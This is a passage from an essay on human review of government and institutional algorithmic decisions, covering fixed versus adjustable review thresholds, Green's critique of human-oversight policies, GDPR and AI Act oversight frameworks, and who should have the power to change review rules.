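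The objection about arbitrary choices is the most serious one for human review, because a price index doesn't reflect changes in the software. Agencies also have no published index for checking whether 10% is still the right share of decisions to review. A scheduled review could cover rules that set such a share too, but the figures may stay the same anyway, as the reference rates in the EU's payment rule have.

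### Letting performance or the firm set it

If the aim is to put reviewers where they do the most good, the threshold should depend on current evidence about errors. Casey and Niblett (2015) take this idea furthest in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predicting that big data and AI will make the choice between rules and standards unnecessary. Legislators would set a goal, and software would turn it into a specific instruction for each situation, which they call a *micro-directive*. A benefits agency would then need no fixed share or cut-off for review, because the software would select the claims for caseworkers to check each day.

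Someone would still have to define the goal and supply the data. The FCA left much of this to firms when it removed the limit on contactless payments, but most public agencies don't bear the consequences of their mistakes as directly as banks do.

Bank capital rules show what can go wrong when firms assess their own risk. Kwak explains that Basel II, an international agreement, let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets and $4 billion of capital, so its leverage ratio is 4%. If its model gives the assets an average risk weight of 50%, they count as $50 billion and its risk-based ratio is 8%. A revised model that lowers the average weight to 40% raises the risk-based ratio to 10%, although the bank has no more capital than before. The new model may be more accurate, but the bank also benefits from it. Kwak mentions gaming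 as one possible reason the risk-based ratios failed to predict the collapse of large banks.

An agency that controls its own scoring program could reduce reviews in the same way, without anyone touching the cut-off.

Haldane proposed treating internal models more sceptically and giving simple leverage ratios equal status with complex ones (Bank of England, 2012). When he presented the paper, Erkki Liikanen, then governor of Finland's central bank, asked whether simple measures should replace the complex ones or complement them. Liikanen said that using both would not be simple but could make sense (Kansas City Fed, *General Discussion*, 2012). A benefits agency could likewise let its risk model choose most cases for review, as long as staff also checked a fixed minimum number chosen at random. The minimum would limit how much the agency could gain from a model that understated risk.

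### The case against relying on human sign-off

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies, including laws, proposals and guidance documents, that call for a person to oversee individual decisions. Green finds two flaws in them. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably do the oversight the policies ask for. Second, by assuming that they can, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or unjust systems.

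Governments often adopt a program because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its bad predictions. Green argues that judging a prediction can be harder than making one. Training reduces some automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

The instructions can also be contradictory. In the Loomis case in 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, at sentencing. The court said that risk scores could improve sentencing, but it upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the sentence would have been the same without the score. Green points out that scores can't improve sentencing without changing some sentences.

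Blame is a separate question from accuracy. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to wrongly arrest a Black man, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work and said the technology had not failed. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more carefully, but holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible because they chose to use the system.

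Green's evidence seems strongest where the reviewer has nothing firm to check, as when a judge has to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. A caseworker, by contrast, can compare a benefit award with a payslip. The live use of Mia in Aberdeen showed that people and a program can also do well together in medicine. So the claim that "people cannot oversee algorithms" is too broad, although an agency shouldn't assume its own staff are an exception.

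### Justifying and testing the system before adoption

Green would require an agency to justify using a program at all, show that any planned human oversight works, and get democratic approval before adopting the program. Green doesn't want programs to run without human reviewers.

Some uses would be banned outright because they violate basic rights. For the rest, the agency would ask how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how trustworthy the program is, given what is at stake:

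| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy program | Mainly or only people decide, with help from the program if research shows a benefit | Only people decide |
| More trustworthy program | Mainly or only the program decides | Mainly or only people decide, with help from the program if research shows a benefit |

A program that checks income against payroll records might belong in the bottom left, where Green says too much human involvement could make decisions worse. Predicting child neglect involves far more judgement, and a high accuracy score would not justify leaving the decision to a program.

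If people and the program are to work together, developers would first test the combination with members of the public in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap. They would then test it with the professionals who will use the program. The agency could adopt the program only if these experiments suggested that it would improve decisions and that staff could do the oversight expected of them. The agency would also need a plan to monitor how staff and the program work together after adoption, for example by checking whether staff override the program more often for some racial groups than others.

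Elected representatives or the public would then review the agency's report. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could publish their plans for comment, as they do with new regulations.

These tests would have stopped some bad systems, but they have two weaknesses for keeping review effective. Laboratory tests often contain far more errors than real work does, so the prevalence effect can make them overstate what reviewers will catch. The council also gives its approval before a system is adopted, and many problems with thresholds arise later. Requiring a new approval for every software update might lead the agency to put off useful updates, but if no updates were reviewed, the original approval would eventually apply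 to software the council had never considered. The council could instead make its approval conditional on measured error and catch rates staying within stated limits, and require a new vote if they didn't.

### Can better-designed oversight answer the objection?

Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, agree that human intervention doesn't solve every problem. They would keep human intervention as part of an organisation's duty to show that it complies with the law. Under the EU's data protection law, the organisation would use an impact assessment to plan the human role, then keep checking that the role was meaningful. The organisation would have to prove that review works and would have less room to blame the reviewer.

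Levitina (2024) adds in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that the assessment should cover the reviewers themselves, including their competence, knowledge and moral character. People affected by a decision may have a right to human review, but they have no say in its quality. Moral character would be the hardest of these qualities to assess fairly, and an agency could misuse the test to remove reviewers who disagree with the agency too often.

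In 2026, Gaube and colleagues proposed a framework that came out of a 2025 seminar on human oversight. They treat oversight as something an organisation can design and test, though they accept that effective oversight is sometimes impossible and that bad oversight can create an illusion of control. They judge its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a count of completed reviews does not show that oversight is effective.

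Gaube and colleagues also separate several jobs that laws often treat as one. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct an error in one patient's report, a system designer might monitor whether the program is becoming less accurate across many patients, and a compliance officer might order the hospital to retrain the program. Most human-review thresholds govern only work like the radiologist's. A hospital could double the number of reports its radiologists check and still have nobody responsible for noticing that the program has changed.

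These replies narrow the disagreement considerably. Everyone here wants evidence that oversight works and agrees that a signature isn't enough. The remaining dispute is partly about who judges that evidence. An organisation usually writes its own impact assessment, so it has the same conflict of interest as a bank with an internal risk model, whereas Green requires outside approval. Better oversight also can't resolve Green's objection about legitimacy. If a use of facial recognition is unjust, a more careful reviewer may only make that use harder to oppose.

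### Who should have the power to change a threshold?

A legislature has the best claim to decide how much risk the public should bear, but it is slow. Congress took 38 years to exempt pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause. A regulator can act faster and knows more about the subject, but it may not use its power, as with the Treasury's cash-reporting threshold. Regulators also come under pressure from governments, as the FCA did before it removed the contactless limit.

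Standards bodies and professional societies have expertise, but they usually can't enforce their recommendations, and they have their own interests. When four societies endorsed lower workload limits for cervical screening, they had good evidence, but their members would also have benefited from a lighter workload. Firms know their own software best, but they also have the most to gain from less review.

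The EU's law on advanced AI lets the Commission change the computing threshold, which suits a measure that can lose much of its meaning within two years. California's law leaves that power with the legislature, which better protects against an agency loosening a rule under pressure.

A law can combine the two by dividing the power to set the threshold. For a benefits program, the legislature could decide what the rule should hold constant, such as the number of escaped errors, and require staff to review between 5% and 30% of decisions. The regulator could set the formula that moves the share within that range, and an independent auditor could supply the error rate. The agency could review more than the formula required, but would need the regulator's permission to review less.

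### Why changes tend to favour less review

Most of the people who ask to change an audit rule want less checking. A bank knows what an audit costs it, but its depositors may not know that the rule exists. Agencies face a similar imbalance, because cutting reviews saves money immediately and the extra errors may never be discovered.

Raising a money threshold in line with prices restores its original reach without loosening the rule. Some changes expand review, as the extension of the disability reviews and FinCEN's border orders show. But a formula can be biased toward higher thresholds. The FDIC's proposal would raise thresholds with inflation but not lower them when prices fall. Hill notes that falling prices have been rare in modern America, so this may hardly matter for banks.

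Whether a rule can raise the review share as well as cut it matters especially when the rule relies on measured error rates, which vary by chance. Suppose an agency's true error rate stays at 2% and it audits 1,000 random decisions each quarter. Its rule cuts the review share by a tenth whenever the measured rate is 1.5% or less, and never raises it. Chance alone will trigger a cut in about 15% of quarters, or about three times in five years. Three cuts would reduce a review share of 10% to about 7.3%, even though the program had not improved. If the rule also reversed one cut whenever the measured rate was 2.5% or more, and could raise the share above 10% in the same way, the cuts and increases caused by chance would roughly cancel out.

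The rule therefore needs triggers for both adding and removing checks, though it can add checks faster than it removes them, as the factory standard does. Someone other than the agency should measure the error rate, because states that benefited from low food-stamp error rates found ways to report low rates.

Public notice matters most when someone changes the formula. The agency can do routine recalculations with the existing formula without a consultation, as long as it publishes the new number and the data behind it. But a change to the definition of an error deserves the same scrutiny as a change to the threshold, since either can cut the number of reviews.

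Expiry dates can help if they apply only to reductions in review, because if the whole requirement expires, those who want no review only have to wait. When a reduction expires, the stricter threshold returns unless the agency can justify renewing the looser one. The stricter threshold should also apply when an audit is late or incomplete, as with the safe default in the earlier benefits example.

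### Which disagreements are about facts?

Several of these disputes depend on things an agency can measure, such as whether its reviewers catch errors and whether a risk model selects the right cases. Researchers could also compare places with fixed and adjustable thresholds to see which let more errors through, though nobody seems to have done this for automated decisions.

Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the data. People would still disagree about how many wrongly delayed payments are worth one prevented fraud, and whether better software should mean fewer errors for claimants or lower costs for taxpayers. Green acknowledges that "improving" a decision can mean making it more accurate or fairer. People who answer to the public should make these choices, which can go unnoticed inside a technical formula.

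The deepest disagreement about values is whether people have a claim to human judgement however accurate the machine is. Lazcoz and de Hert connect Europe's rules on automated decisions with a fear of being dehumanised like Joseph K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who can't reason with the authority that condemns him. Someone who believes people have this claim could accept a human reviewer who makes slightly more mistakes than the program, because they value being heard as well as accuracy, while someone who cares only about outcomes would consider that reviewer harmful. Green, taking a middle position, doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision but argues that justice requires human judgement where a case raises ethical questions or depends on context.

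A share rule honours such a claim poorly, because it denies human judgement to everyone whose case isn't picked, even if the program makes no mistakes. A right to ask for a person honours it better, but only if people know they have that right.
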